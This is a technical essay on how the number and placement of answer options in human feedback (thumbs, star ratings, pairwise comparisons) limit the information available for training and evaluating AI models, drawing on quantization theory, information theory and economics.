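These shares apply only when the thresholds surround the score. Wu and colleagues compared their best menus with a common rule of thumb that spreads the thresholds from −3 to 3 to cover nearly the whole distribution. With three answers, the only thresholds are −3 and 3, so almost every observation falls into the middle answer. The share kept is then 0.029, less than a twentieth of what a well-placed thumbs question keeps. With four answers the rule keeps 0.653, barely more than the thumbs question, and with five it keeps 0.746, less than three well-placed answers. The rule nearly matches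 the best menu only on fine scales. With 20 answers it keeps 0.991, compared with 0.993 for the best menu.

Raters' thresholds depend on how they understand the labels, and the replies may all be better or worse than the labels assume. For the running example, the formula gives these shares:

| Score of the reply | Thumbs, threshold at 0 | Five stars, thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
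| 0 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

At a score of 3, raters give five stars 93% of the time, and an answer that nearly everyone gives reveals little. A developer who wants to distinguish replies with scores near 2 would keep 0.64 of the information with the five-star menu. A yes-or-no question with its threshold at 2, perhaps "Is this reply excellent?" instead of "Is this reply acceptable?", would keep just as much. Three answers with thresholds at about 1.4 and 2.6 would keep 0.81.

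Hu and colleagues found the same effect in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They took 200 films, chose four thresholds to match the overall shares of one to five stars, and gave each film the score that matched its average rating. They then measured the information in a rating of the tenth-best film, since a company choosing ten films has to decide about films of that quality. A five-point rating kept 0.78 of the information and a like-or-dislike answer kept 0.45, the figure for a film that about five in six customers like. The like-or-dislike answer kept less because its threshold, between three and four stars, was well below the best films.

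The five-point scale's advantage was therefore 1.73 to 1, before allowing for customers who abandon a longer scale. It fell to 1.63 when the company chose 20 films, because the twentieth-best film lies closer to the threshold. A yes-or-no question with its threshold exactly at the tenth-best film would keep 0.64, which would cut the advantage to about 1.2. All these figures assume that customers who see two buttons would draw the line between three and four stars and answer as consistently as they did with stars, which Hu's team didn't test on people.

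Comparisons avoid much of this problem because the other reply serves as the threshold. Suppose two replies have scores of 2.0 and 2.3, and the developer wants to estimate the gap. The information about the gap is roughly 0.05 from one thumbs answer on each reply, 0.29 from one star rating on each, and 0.31 from a single comparison, even though a comparison has only two possible answers. This helps explain why comparisons work well for replies that are all quite good. They are much less useful when the gap is wide, because nearly every rater picks the same reply.

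### Choosing the score at which to measure

Information varies with the score, and the developer doesn't know the scores in advance. One approach is to average $I(w)$ over the scores that replies are likely to have. When the ratings will decide which items to select, Hu and colleagues instead recommend measuring information at the cutoff, the value an item has to exceed to be chosen, because an error about a very good or very bad item rarely changes the selection.

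The exact cutoff is also unknown, so they average over where it may fall. The loss from wrong selections grows with the variance of the estimates, which is one over the information $I$, so they average $1/I$ and invert the result. If the cutoff is equally likely to fall where the information is 0.6 or 0.2, this method gives 0.3, while the plain average is 0.4.

They tested both approaches by simulating the choice of 6 products out of 60. A simplified model that used the information at the cutoff predicted the decision loss to within about 7% for 1 to 100 answers per product. Predictions based on the plain average could be off by about half. They understated the loss most when the best products lay far above a like-or-dislike scale's single threshold, because the average included many mediocre products for which that threshold worked well. However, the plain average predicted estimation error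 more accurately in most settings.

Where to measure depends on the decision. A team with a fixed standard for publishing replies should measure at that standard. A team training a model probably needs good information near the top of the range, because training pushes the model towards the replies with the highest predicted scores.

### Estimating the figures from pilot ratings

A small pilot study is enough to estimate these quantities. For a reply that many raters have judged, the calculation needs only the share of raters who gave each answer. The table shows 100 ratings for each of two invented replies.

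| | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of one, two, three, four and five stars | 10, 20, 30, 25, 15 | 1, 2, 7, 20, 70 |
| Share kept by five stars | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Share kept if four and five stars become "up" and the rest "down" | 0.62 | 0.34 |

For reply X, the running totals are 10%, 30%, 60% and 85%. A standard normal variable falls below −1.28, −0.52, 0.25 and 1.04 with these probabilities, so the four thresholds lie at those values relative to the reply's score. Putting them into the formula gives 0.92.

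A full pilot could proceed as follows:

1. Choose replies like those the real decision will concern, including some near the cutoff. Have several raters judge each one, and have some raters judge the same reply twice without seeing their earlier answer.

2. Fit the ordered-probit model to all the ratings together, with the standard deviation of the error set to 1. This gives one set of thresholds for the menu and one score for each reply. Fitting the replies jointly matters when each has only 10 or 20 ratings, because the shares of rare answers are then unreliable.

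3. Compare the shares that the model predicts for each reply with the actual ones. Large differences suggest that raters don't use the same thresholds throughout, or that the errors aren't normal. The shares also mix rater error with disagreement, which the repeated judgments help to separate.

4. Compute $I(w)$ at the scores that matter for the decision. Then merge neighbouring answers and compute it again to see what a shorter menu would keep.

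5. Repeat steps 2 and 4 on random resamples of the replies, to see how far the results depend on the particular replies in the pilot.

6. If the choice between two menus matters, assign raters to them at random. Merging answers on paper assumes that the remaining thresholds stay where they were, and raters may move them when they see fewer options.

For comparisons, the repeated judgments can also be used to estimate how many bits one answer reveals. If raters repeat a share $a$ of their choices, and all pairs are equally hard, then $p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2a-1}\right)$. For example, if raters repeat 82% of their choices, then $p = 0.9$ and each answer reveals 0.53 bits.

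### Signs of a poor scale

The clearest warning is answers piled up at one end. For reply Y, 70% of the ratings are five stars, and the share kept is well below reply X's on the same menu. If most replies in the pilot look like Y, the developer needs finer distinctions at the top, such as splitting "good" into "good" and "excellent". Adding options at the bottom would do almost nothing, since merging one, two and three stars for reply Y lowers the share kept only from 0.64 to 0.63.

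Animal breeders face the same problem when they predict traits from genes. *Reduction in accuracy of genomic prediction for ordered categorical data* simulated data in which most scores fell in one extreme category. With these scores, it took up to 2.25 times as many animals to match the accuracy of continuous measurements from 1,000 animals. According to the study, the loss should be smaller when scores are spread more evenly. Yes-or-no data also gave worse predictions as the split moved away from 50:50.

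Answers that raters never choose add nothing to the formula, so a five-point menu with two unused answers is in effect a three-point menu. Rarely used answers are harder to judge, and counting them may not be enough. *Adapting a self-efficacy scale to the task of teaching scientific reasoning* examined a five-point questionnaire on which respondents chose the lowest category far less often than the others. Every category had at least 10 answers, enough by the study's standard, and the estimated steps between categories rose in the right order. But the lowest category failed a check of whether the people who chose it were those whose overall results placed them there.

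An answer may go unused because of the replies in the pilot rather than a fault in the menu. If the pilot contained no bad replies, for example, raters had no reason to give one star. Before removing that answer, the developer should add some bad replies to the pilot, because without a one-star option raters couldn't distinguish bad replies from mediocre ones later.

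## Bounding the loss when values have several dimensions

A rater who finds a reply accurate, slightly too long and rather tactless has made three judgments. Expressed as numbers, these judgments form a value vector. A menu of five answers sorts all possible vectors into five cells, and the developer can't distinguish between vectors in the same cell. The loss depends mostly on how many answers the menu has and how many qualities vary. Quantization theory gives a minimum loss that holds however well the developer words the answers.

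To isolate the effect of the menu, we assume for now that the rater makes no errors. The developer knows which vectors lead to which answer and estimates each vector as the average of its cell, which minimizes the mean squared error. The squared error for a vector is the sum of the squared errors in each quality.

### One quality

Suppose a quality has a score that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A menu of $k$ answers divides this range into $k$ equal cells of width $h = 1/k$. The developer guesses the middle of the cell, so the error is equally likely to be anything from $-h/2$ to $h/2$. Its mean square is

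$$\frac{1}{h}\int_{-h/2}^{h/2} x^2\,dx = \frac{h^2}{12} = \frac{1}{12k^2}.$$

With no answer, the whole range is a single cell and the error is 1/12, the variance of the score. A menu of $k$ answers therefore leaves a fraction $k^{-2}$ of the original variance. Thumbs up or down leaves 25%, and five stars leave 4%. The best five-answer menu for a normal variable leaves twice as much, 8%, because a normal distribution has long tails.

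### Several qualities

Now suppose there are $d$ such qualities, all independent and equally important. Their variances add up to $d/12$. If the menu divides each quality into $m$ equal parts, it needs one answer for every combination of parts, so $k = m^d$. Each quality keeps an error of $1/(12m^2)$, and the total is $d/(12m^2)$. The fraction of the variance left is

$$\frac{d/(12m^2)}{d/12} = m^{-2} = k^{-2/d}.$$

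Pagès (2007), in *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications*, gives the same error for this grid.

As the number of qualities grows, each extra answer reduces the error by less. Along this curve, doubling the number of answers cuts the error to 25% of its previous level with one quality, 71% with four and 87% with ten. Reducing the error to 4% of the variance requires dividing each quality into five parts, which means 5 answers for one quality, 625 for four and about 9.8 million for ten. No rater could choose from a list that long, but 24 yes-or-no questions have more possible combinations of answers than that.

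Real menus are too short for even the coarsest grid over ten qualities, which needs 1,024 answers. One yes-or-no answer can halve the range of a single quality, for instance by showing whether a reply is more or less accurate than the midpoint. This removes three quarters of that quality's variance. Since the quality accounts for a tenth of the total variance, the answer removes 7.5% of the total and leaves 92.5%.

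A better yes-or-no question couldn't remove much more variance. The averages of its two cells lie on a straight line, so the answer can account only for variance along that line, which is 10% of the total. In general, a question with $k$ possible answers can account for variance in at most $k-1$ independent directions. Any question with five possible answers about ten equal, independent qualities therefore leaves at least 60% of the variance.

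### Why no other menu does much better

The cells of a grid are small cubes, and cells of another shape might have less spread. Comparing cells with balls puts an upper limit on how much a developer could gain by changing the shape.

If $a$ is the developer's guess for a cell of volume $v$, we can compare the cell with a ball of the same volume centered at $a$. Points in the cell but outside the ball are farther from $a$ than the ball's radius, while points in the ball but outside the cell are within that radius. These two regions have equal volume, so replacing the cell with the ball cannot increase the mean squared distance from $a$. Therefore, no cell has less spread than a ball of the same volume.

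A ball of radius $r$ has a mean squared distance of $\frac{d}{d+2}r^2$ from its centre. Its volume is $V_d r^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For a cell of volume $v$, the mean squared distance is therefore at least

$$\frac{d}{d+2}\left(\frac{v}{V_d}\right)^{2/d}.$$

The cube of possible vectors has volume 1, so a vector falls into a cell with probability equal to the cell's volume. Weighting each cell by its probability gives a total error of at least

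$$\frac{d}{d+2}\,V_d^{-2/d}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i^{\,1+2/d}.$$

Because the power $1 + 2/d$ is greater than 1, the sum is smallest when all cells have the same volume, $1/k$. It then equals $k^{-2/d}$. Dividing by the original variance $d/12$ gives the bound:

$$\text{fraction left} \;\ge\; c_d\,k^{-2/d}, \qquad c_d = \frac{12}{(d+2)\,V_d^{2/d}}.$$

Changing the shape can't reduce the error below $c_d$ times the grid's. The factor $c_d$ is 1 for one quality, 0.90 for four and 0.83 for ten, and it approaches 0.70 as the number of qualities grows. The exponent is the same as the grid's.

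| Qualities | Answers in a grid that leaves 4% of the variance | Fewest answers that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 |
| 4 | 625 | 507 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | About 3.8 million |

Balls don't fit together without gaps, so with two or more qualities no menu reaches the bound. With two qualities and many answers, the best cells are hexagons, which leave about 4% less error than squares. Pagès notes that nobody knows the exact constant for three or more qualities. The bound also understates the loss for short menus. With two answers and ten qualities, it allows an answer to remove 28% of the variance, but the argument about straight lines shows that the limit is 10%.

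### Values that are not spread evenly

People's values don't fill a cube evenly. Zador's theorem, named after the engineer Paul Zador, extends the rate to nearly all distributions. Let $f$ be the density of the value vectors and $D_k$ the smallest squared error that any menu of $k$ answers can reach. As $k$ grows, the ratio of the two sides here approaches 1:

$$D_k \approx J_d\left(\int f(x)^{\frac{d}{d+2}}\,dx\right)^{\frac{d+2}{d}} k^{-2/d}.$$

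$J_d$ is the constant for vectors spread evenly over the cube, and lies between the ball bound and the grid's $d/12$. The integral measures how widely the vectors spread. It is small when most of them cluster in a few regions, since a menu can then have small cells where vectors are common and large ones where they are rare.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the distribution of the vectors must not have extremely long tails, which means that the average of $|X|^{2+\eta}$ must be finite for some $\eta > 0$, where $|X|$ is the length of a vector. Any bounded scale satisfies this. *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) notes that this condition can't be dropped in general, but *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) gives an exception for distributions that look the same in every direction, which need only a finite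 variance. Second, at least part of the distribution must have a density. If all the vectors lie on a surface inside the space, the error falls faster than $k^{-2/d}$.

The formula applies to long menus and can be well off for short ones. For a single normal variable, *Provably Near-Optimal PQ in the Extended Zador Model* (Liberty, Padaki and Ingber, 2026) gives a constant of about 2.72. With five answers, the formula then predicts that 10.9% of the variance remains, but the true figure is 8.0%. Pagès also cites an upper bound that holds for menus of any length and falls at the same rate, but its constant is unspecified, so a developer can't compute a loss from it.

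Claude Shannon's information theory gives a better floor for normal values, one that holds for every $k$. If $d$ qualities are normal, independent and equally variable, a menu of $k$ answers leaves at least $k^{-2/d}$ of their variance. For ten such qualities, the 9.8 million answers in the table are therefore a strict minimum, and one yes-or-no answer can remove at most 13% of the variance. Asking whether one quality is above or below its average removes 6.4%.

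### When squared error is the right loss

Squared error suits decisions in which the developer adjusts something continuously and the result gets gradually worse on either side of the best setting. For example, when a developer chooses how long replies should be, the value curve is flat at the ideal length, so a small change from it loses almost nothing, and the loss grows with the square of the distance. If missing the ideal by 10 words reduces the value by 1 point, missing it by 20 reduces it by about 4.

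This holds only if the value curve has a smooth peak. If value falls in a straight line on both sides of a sharp peak, the loss is proportional to the distance itself. Pagès proves the matching results for estimating averages. Quantization error grows with the distance for functions whose slope is only known to be bounded, and with the squared distance for smooth functions if each cell's representative is the cell's average. A grid with $m$ parts per quality reduces the mean distance to $1/m$ of its original value and the mean squared distance to $1/m^2$. With a sharp peak, the 9.8 million answers for ten qualities would therefore leave 20% of the original loss instead of 4%.

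A menu that gives a more accurate estimate of the gap in value between two replies can still lead to a worse choice between them. Suppose the gap between replies A and B is equally likely to lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, and the developer has to pick one. A forced comparison splits this range into two cells at zero. The mean squared error of the estimated gap is 1/48, but the developer always picks the better reply. A five-point menu with equal cells reduces the error to 1/300, but its middle answer, "about the same", covers every gap from −0.1 to 0.1. A fifth of pairs get this answer, and the developer has to guess which reply is better, so the average decision loss over all pairs is 0.005.

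Squared error becomes relevant again if the developer doesn't yet know what the choice will be. Suppose a reply has the true score $x$ and the estimate $\hat{x}$, and the developer will publish it if the estimate exceeds a standard $c$. The decision is wrong only when $c$ lies between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and it then costs $|x - c|$. If $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected cost is

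$$\int_0^{|x-\hat{x}|} t\,dt = \frac{(x-\hat{x})^2}{2}.$$

A developer who collects data for many future decisions with different standards can therefore use squared error as a reasonable summary. A developer who knows the standard in advance should place a threshold at that standard.

### Finite menus in economics

Economists have applied the same mathematics to sellers who can offer only a few versions of a product. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Information*, Bergemann, Shen and colleagues assume that a buyer of type $\theta$ values a quantity $q$ at $\theta q$, and that producing it costs $q^2/2$. The surplus is largest at $q = \theta$, where it equals $\theta^2/2$, and any other quantity reduces it by $(\theta - q)^2/2$. The welfare loss from a short menu is therefore half the mean squared error, and the best menu is the one that best quantizes the buyers' types.

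If types are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the loss with $k$ quantities is $1/(24k^2)$. Unlimited choice would create an average surplus of 1/6, of which a menu of five quantities loses 1% and a single quantity for everyone loses 25%. For any other distribution on the same range, the loss is at most $1/(8k^2)$, because the variance inside a cell of width $1/k$ can't exceed $1/(4k^2)$.

In *Multi-dimensional Mechanism Design with Limited Information*, Bergemann, Shen and colleagues (2012) find that the welfare loss falls in proportion to $d/M^{2/d}$, where $M$ is the number of choices on the menu and $d$ the number of goods. This has the same form as half the squared error of the grid, $d/(24M^{2/d})$. Bergemann, Yeh and Zhang (2021) confirm the rate for finite menus in a later version, *Nonlinear Pricing with Finite Information*, and explain why the menus are short by a limit on communication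 between buyer and seller.

A limited set of answers resembles a language with few words. *Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) studies a speaker who observes a point in a space of several dimensions and can send one of a fixed number of words. A listener hears the word and guesses the point. The speaker and listener share a loss that rises with the distance between the guess and the point, at a constant or increasing rate.

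The best languages use every word, since an unused word could always split an existing cell (the set of cases that share a word) in two. Each word has a typical case, or prototype, and the speaker uses the word whose prototype is nearest. Choosing words at random never helps. The listener's guess is the best estimate for the cell, which is the average if the loss is squared distance. The cells are convex, so any point between two points with the same word also gets that word. By this standard, an answer that merges unlike cases, such as "both bad / cannot judge", is a poor choice for a limited menu.

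The paper works out the case of two words and two evenly spread qualities. Splitting the square into halves along one quality leaves a squared error of 5/48, or 62.5% of the original variance. Splitting it along the diagonal, which amounts to asking whether the two qualities add up to a high total, leaves 1/9, or 66.7%. Both are equilibria, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. But the diagonal convention isn't stable, so a population that drifts slightly away from it doesn't come back.

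Poor conventions can also be stable. If one quality varies over a range of 1 and the other over a range of 0.9, two words work better when they split the wider range. Splitting the narrower range leaves 13% more error, but no small change in how people speak or listen reduces that error. The poorer convention is stable in this way whenever the narrower range is more than about 82% of the wider one. Raters and developers could get stuck similarly, with thumbs up coming to mean "polite" when "accurate" would tell the developer more. A developer who only refines existing labels wouldn't discover that it's better to ask about accuracy.

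In simulations with more words, Jäger and colleagues found that the stable cells became hexagons when points were spread evenly over a square. When some points were much more common than others, the language had separate words for small regions of common points and single words for large regions of rare ones. This is efficient on average, but an AI developer may care a great deal about rare cases, such as dangerous medical advice, and would then have to give them extra weight in the squared error.

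### What carries over to raters

The lower bound on the loss assumes only that the rater's judgment is a vector of $d$ numbers with a known distribution, that the loss is squared distance, and that the rater gives one of $k$ answers. The bound holds even if the rater doesn't follow sensible thresholds or share the developer's aims, because it covers every possible way of assigning vectors to answers. Random errors can't lower the loss below the bound either.

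Reaching the minimum is much harder, and here the economic models assume things that are doubtful for raters:

- The people who give and receive the answers want the same result. A small conflict of interest distorts the cells, and a large one can make informative answers impossible. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a sender whose aims may differ from the receiver's, and prove that adding a message to a menu of $k$ raises the sender's payoff by at most $2/(k-1)$ times its current level. A sixth answer could therefore add up to half. This limits the benefit to the sender, not to the person who reads the answer.

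- Both sides know how the cells divide the space. A developer who assumes that three stars mean "average" will guess wrongly if raters use three stars for anything that isn't excellent.

- The answer arrives as the sender intended. *Effects of noise on the grammar of language* adds messages that people can confuse, with similar ones confused most often. The best language then gives clearly different labels to cases that would be costly to mix up, and it may use middling words less and extreme ones more. Menus that are efficient for flawless raters may thus be wrong for careless ones.

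- Values really form a vector. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows how much depends on this. Selecting one of 9.8 million cells takes only about 23 bits, and the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of qualities. But suppose the developer knows only that two people's satisfaction never falls when any objective improves. Finding an outcome that is exactly best for the two together can then take a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The researchers therefore assume that satisfaction is a weighted sum.

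No paper seems to have applied the $k^{-2/d}$ rate to raters of AI outputs, though some recent ones address similar problems. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats the person giving feedback as a channel with two stages, from what people want to the judgment they form, and from that judgment to the feedback. The channel's capacity limits how much information gets through, but the number of available answers is not limited. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) studies large populations in which each person may supply as little as one bit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment from human feedback as approximation under limited information and measures the loss in the worst case, as the work on distortion does. *Two is better than one* (2026) optimises two-answer scales for online platforms, but each item's quality has only one dimension.

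The bound is standard mathematics and applies to raters without further proof. The size of the loss depends on how many dimensions raters' values have and how evenly the variance is spread among them, and nobody has established either empirically.

### When the loss is smaller

All the figures for ten qualities assume that the qualities are independent and vary equally. Correlation can make the problem much easier. Bergemann and colleagues studied several goods and found that a menu that uses correlation significantly reduces the welfare loss.

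Suppose ten qualities of a reply are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Accurate replies then also tend to be clear, polite and well organised. Overall quality, the direction that weights all ten equally, has a variance of 8.2, which is 82% of the total of 10. The other nine directions have a variance of only 0.2 each. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down question about overall quality, with its threshold in the middle, removes 52% of the total variance. If the qualities were independent, it would remove 6.4%.

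Liberty and colleagues use a method called reverse water-filling to compute the floor in such cases. It divides the available bits among the uncorrelated directions so that every direction that gets bits is left with the same error. A direction whose variance is below that level gets no bits, and its whole variance remains as error.

| Variance left | Fewest answers, ten independent qualities | Fewest answers, ten qualities with correlations of 0.8 |
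|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,125 | 7 |
| 4% | About 9.8 million | About 20,000 |

These figures are lower bounds for normally distributed values, and real menus need somewhat more answers. When Liberty and colleagues divided simulated data in 4 to 32 dimensions into 256 cells, this kind of bound was 6 to 35% below the error they measured. For the correlated qualities, ten well-placed answers about overall quality are enough to reduce the loss to 20%. Reducing it to 4% would still take too many answers for one menu, because it requires detail about the nine weaker directions.

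A developer can estimate the correlations by having some raters score each quality separately in a pilot. These scores may overstate the correlations, since a rater who likes a reply overall may score it higher on every quality. The developer should also scale the qualities by how much errors in them matter. If an error in safety is 100 times as bad as an equal error in style, the safety scores should be multiplied by 10 before the calculation, because the loss depends on the square of the error. Otherwise the method could leave out safety just because most replies are about equally safe.

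In this scaling, $d$ counts only the qualities that affect a rater's decision, so the number of qualities a rater can list is a poor guide to it. If a rater notices ten qualities in a reply but only two affect the decision, the relevant exponent is the one for $d = 2$, and a menu of 25 answers leaves unresolved 4% of the variance that matters.

The loss shrinks most when a decision depends on a single combination of the qualities. Suppose the developer needs only the sum of ten equal, independent qualities, to pick replies with a high total. The problem then has one dimension, and the loss falls roughly as $k^{-2}$. A thumbs question about the total removes 64% of the variance in the total. It removes only 6.4% of the variance in the vector, but the developer doesn't need to know the separate qualities for this decision.

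This holds only while the weights in the sum stay the same. If the developer later builds a version for doctors, in which accuracy counts for much more than brevity, the old answers don't show which replies were accurate and which were merely brief. They leave almost 94% of the variance in the vector unexplained, so the developer would have to ask the raters again.

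## Whether more answers make up for coarse ones

The lower bound for a menu limits what a developer can learn about a value vector from one answer. A developer who asks the same person 20 yes-or-no questions receives one of 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers, so together the questions work like a very long menu. But most of those sequences may never occur, and the ones that do may not distinguish value vectors that differ in important ways. How much extra answers help depends largely on which questions the developer asks and what kind of errors raters make.

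### How comparisons divide the possible values

Suppose a rater makes no errors and scores each reply as a weighted sum of its qualities. Accuracy has a weight of 1, and four other qualities, including brevity, have unknown weights between 0 and 1. Reply A is better on accuracy by 0.5, reply B is better on brevity by 1, and they are otherwise equal. The rater's choice then shows whether their weight for brevity is below 0.5 (if they pick A) or above it (if they pick B).

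The boundary between these two groups is a plane through the four-dimensional space of possible weights. Every comparison cuts the space with such a plane, which is slanted if the replies differ in several of the unknown qualities. Each new plane adds one cell for every existing cell it passes through, but it usually can't pass through all of them. In two dimensions, for example, two lines make four cells, and a third line can cross only three of those. In $d$ dimensions, $N$ comparisons fixed in advance make at most

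$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N}{i}$$

cells. For 20 comparisons and four unknown weights, this is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196. Only about one in 169 of the possible answer sequences can therefore occur.

The single-menu bound also applies to the cells. If the four weights are independent and evenly spread, 6,196 cells leave at least 1.1% of the weights' variance unexplained. A simple plan comes fairly close, leaving 2.8%. It uses five comparisons for each quality, with thresholds at one sixth, two sixths and so on, to divide each weight's range into six equal parts.

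For large $N$, the number of cells grows in proportion to $N^d$, so the bound on the remaining variance falls in proportion to $1/N^2$. Doubling the number of fixed comparisons can therefore cut the remaining variance to about a quarter, however many qualities there are. With ten unknown weights, 40 comparisons (four for each quality) leave 4% of the variance, while a single grid menu would need 9.8 million answers to achieve the same result.

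The comparisons have to differ in direction, though. A menu that records strength of preference cuts the space with several parallel planes, which locate the weights more precisely along only one line. With ten equally variable and independent weights, an infinitely fine strength scale on a single pair would leave 90% of the variance. Ten plain comparisons, each splitting the range of a different weight in half, would leave 25%.

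### Choosing each question after the last answer

A developer who waits for each answer can do better still by placing the next plane through the middle of the remaining cell. Each question then depends on the rater's earlier answers, so $N$ questions can separate up to $2^N$ cells. In the example with four weights, five halvings per quality divide each weight's range into 32 parts, so the same 20 questions leave 0.1% of the variance instead of 2.8%.

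Halving the remaining space of possible weights doesn't always halve the uncertainty that matters. Twenty comparisons that test only brevity would determine its weight almost exactly but provide no information about the other three weights. The developer also needs pairs of replies that differ by the right amounts in the right qualities, and these may be hard to find or generate.

One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and the later questions then narrow down a region that doesn't contain the rater's weights. If each answer is correct with probability 0.8, it carries at most 0.28 bits, so collecting the 20 bits in this example takes at least 72 questions. To recover from errors, a practical method has to repeat some questions or keep several regions under consideration.

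*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated adaptive comparisons between 100 items with hidden scores, using raters who made errors and could declare ties. For each pair, the best method multiplies the two items' estimated chances of winning. The product is largest when the chances are equal, so the method favours close pairs and discards those with a predictable winner. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 before its scores correlated better with the true ones than the best method's did.

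A sevenfold saving is probably too much to expect when training a language model. In the simulation each item had its own score, unrelated to any text, whereas a reward model can learn about one reply from comparisons of similar replies. The two methods also computed the scores differently, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole gap. A developer can draw up random pairs before anyone starts rating, but an adaptive method needs the answers from one round to choose the pairs for the next.

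### When random error reveals distance

Raters' errors slow down a search for the right cell, but they can help when the developer can't move the threshold. Suppose all raters perceive a reply's score exactly and use the same threshold to answer a yes-or-no question. They will all give the same answer, so the developer learns no more from a thousand raters than from one, only whether the score is above or below the threshold.

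If each rater perceives the score with an independent error of standard deviation 1, the approval rate also depends on how far the reply is from the threshold. It is 69% for a reply 0.5 above the threshold, 84% for a reply 1 above it and 98% for a reply 2 above it. With 100 raters, a developer can estimate this distance with a standard error of about 0.13 in the first case, 0.15 in the second and 0.28 in the third.

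There is a best amount of error for each distance. For a reply that lies exactly 1 above the threshold, the Fisher information in one answer changes as follows:

| Standard deviation of the error | Approval rate | Information about the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 99.997% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 0.15 |

With very little error, the raters nearly always agree, so the developer can't tell how far above the threshold the reply is. With a lot of error, the approval rate changes only slightly with the score. The answers give the most information when the error's standard deviation is a little under two thirds of the distance between the score and the threshold.

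It would rarely make sense to encourage errors for this reason. If raters could report their perceptions directly, less error would always be better. Even when raters can only answer yes or no, a developer who can vary the threshold from question to question gets the same benefit without making raters less reliable.

Estimating how much better one response is than another from an approval rate requires several answers to the same question, or to questions similar enough to pool. Many datasets have only one answer per pair, so the reward model has to pool answers across pairs. If it groups an important improvement with trivial ones, it will learn a value somewhere between their true sizes.

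The developer also has to know the distribution of the errors. An approval rate of 84% means a distance of 1 if the standard deviation is 1, but a distance of 2 if the standard deviation is 2. If raters err more on long technical replies than on short ones, the same approval rate can mean a different distance for each. The shape of the distribution matters most when raters nearly all agree. An approval rate of 99.9% implies a distance of 3.1 with normal errors, but about 4.1 with the logistic errors of the Bradley-Terry model, even when the two curves match closely around 50%.

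Finally, more answers make up for coarse ones only if the raters' errors are independent. If a confident tone misleads every rater in the same way, more answers give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

### Decisions about uncertain facts

When raters don't know all the facts, their yes-or-no decisions can also reveal how strong their preferences are. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of $c$, and failing to treat a heart attack incurs a loss of $1-c$. The doctor minimises the expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$.

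If the doctor starts treating at a probability of 20%, then $c$ is 0.2, and a missed heart attack is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This ratio is cardinal information, although the doctor only decides yes or no. Comparisons between known outcomes can't reveal it, because everyone would treat a patient who was certainly having a heart attack and nobody would treat one who certainly wasn't. Laidlaw and Russell prove that when the correct decision is always obvious, no number of observed decisions can reliably determine $c$.

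When there is real uncertainty, an observer needs to see at least one case just above the doctor's threshold and one just below it. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities of a heart attack are evenly spread between 0 and 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 74 decisions locate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell also show that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

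This result is different from the benefit of random error, because the doctor here applies the threshold perfectly and the uncertainty is about whether the patient is having a heart attack. The observer must also know the probability that the doctor assigned to each case. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that people may weigh probabilities in ways other than by expected cost.

The same idea could be useful for feedback on AI. A developer could learn how raters weigh a needless refusal against a harmful answer by showing them requests that might be innocent or malicious and stating the probability of each. Clearly innocent and clearly malicious requests would reveal little about the trade-off, no matter how many raters judged them.

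### When extra labels cannot help

*The Alignment Bottleneck* concludes, more pessimistically, that adding labels alone can't reduce error below a certain level. It presents a lower bound on error that doesn't depend on dataset size.

The proof starts from a codebook, a list of $M$ possible targets, or things a person might really want, each paired with an action that suits it. That action has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ for its target, and any action that suits a different target has a loss of at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$. The system receives an answer and has to choose an action without knowing which of the $M$ equally likely targets produced it.

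Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often the system can find the right target. Before the answer, it lacks $\log_2 M$ bits. If the answer carries $C$ bits, it still lacks $\log_2 M - C$. Suppose someone then reveals whether the system's guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit, and names the correct target if it was wrong, which takes at most $\log_2 M$ bits. That would remove all remaining doubt. If $P$ is the probability of a wrong guess, then $\log_2 M - C \le 1 + P\log_2 M$. Rearranging this and multiplying by the loss from a wrong guess gives

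$$\text{expected loss} \;\ge\; (\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

whenever the right-hand side is positive.

With 1,024 targets, an answer that carries 1 bit, and a loss of 0 for the right action and 1 for any other, the expected loss is at least $1 - 2/10$, or 0.8. The loss from a plain yes-or-no answer is even higher, because two answers can lead to at most two different guesses, so the system is wrong in at least 1,022 of the 1,024 cases.

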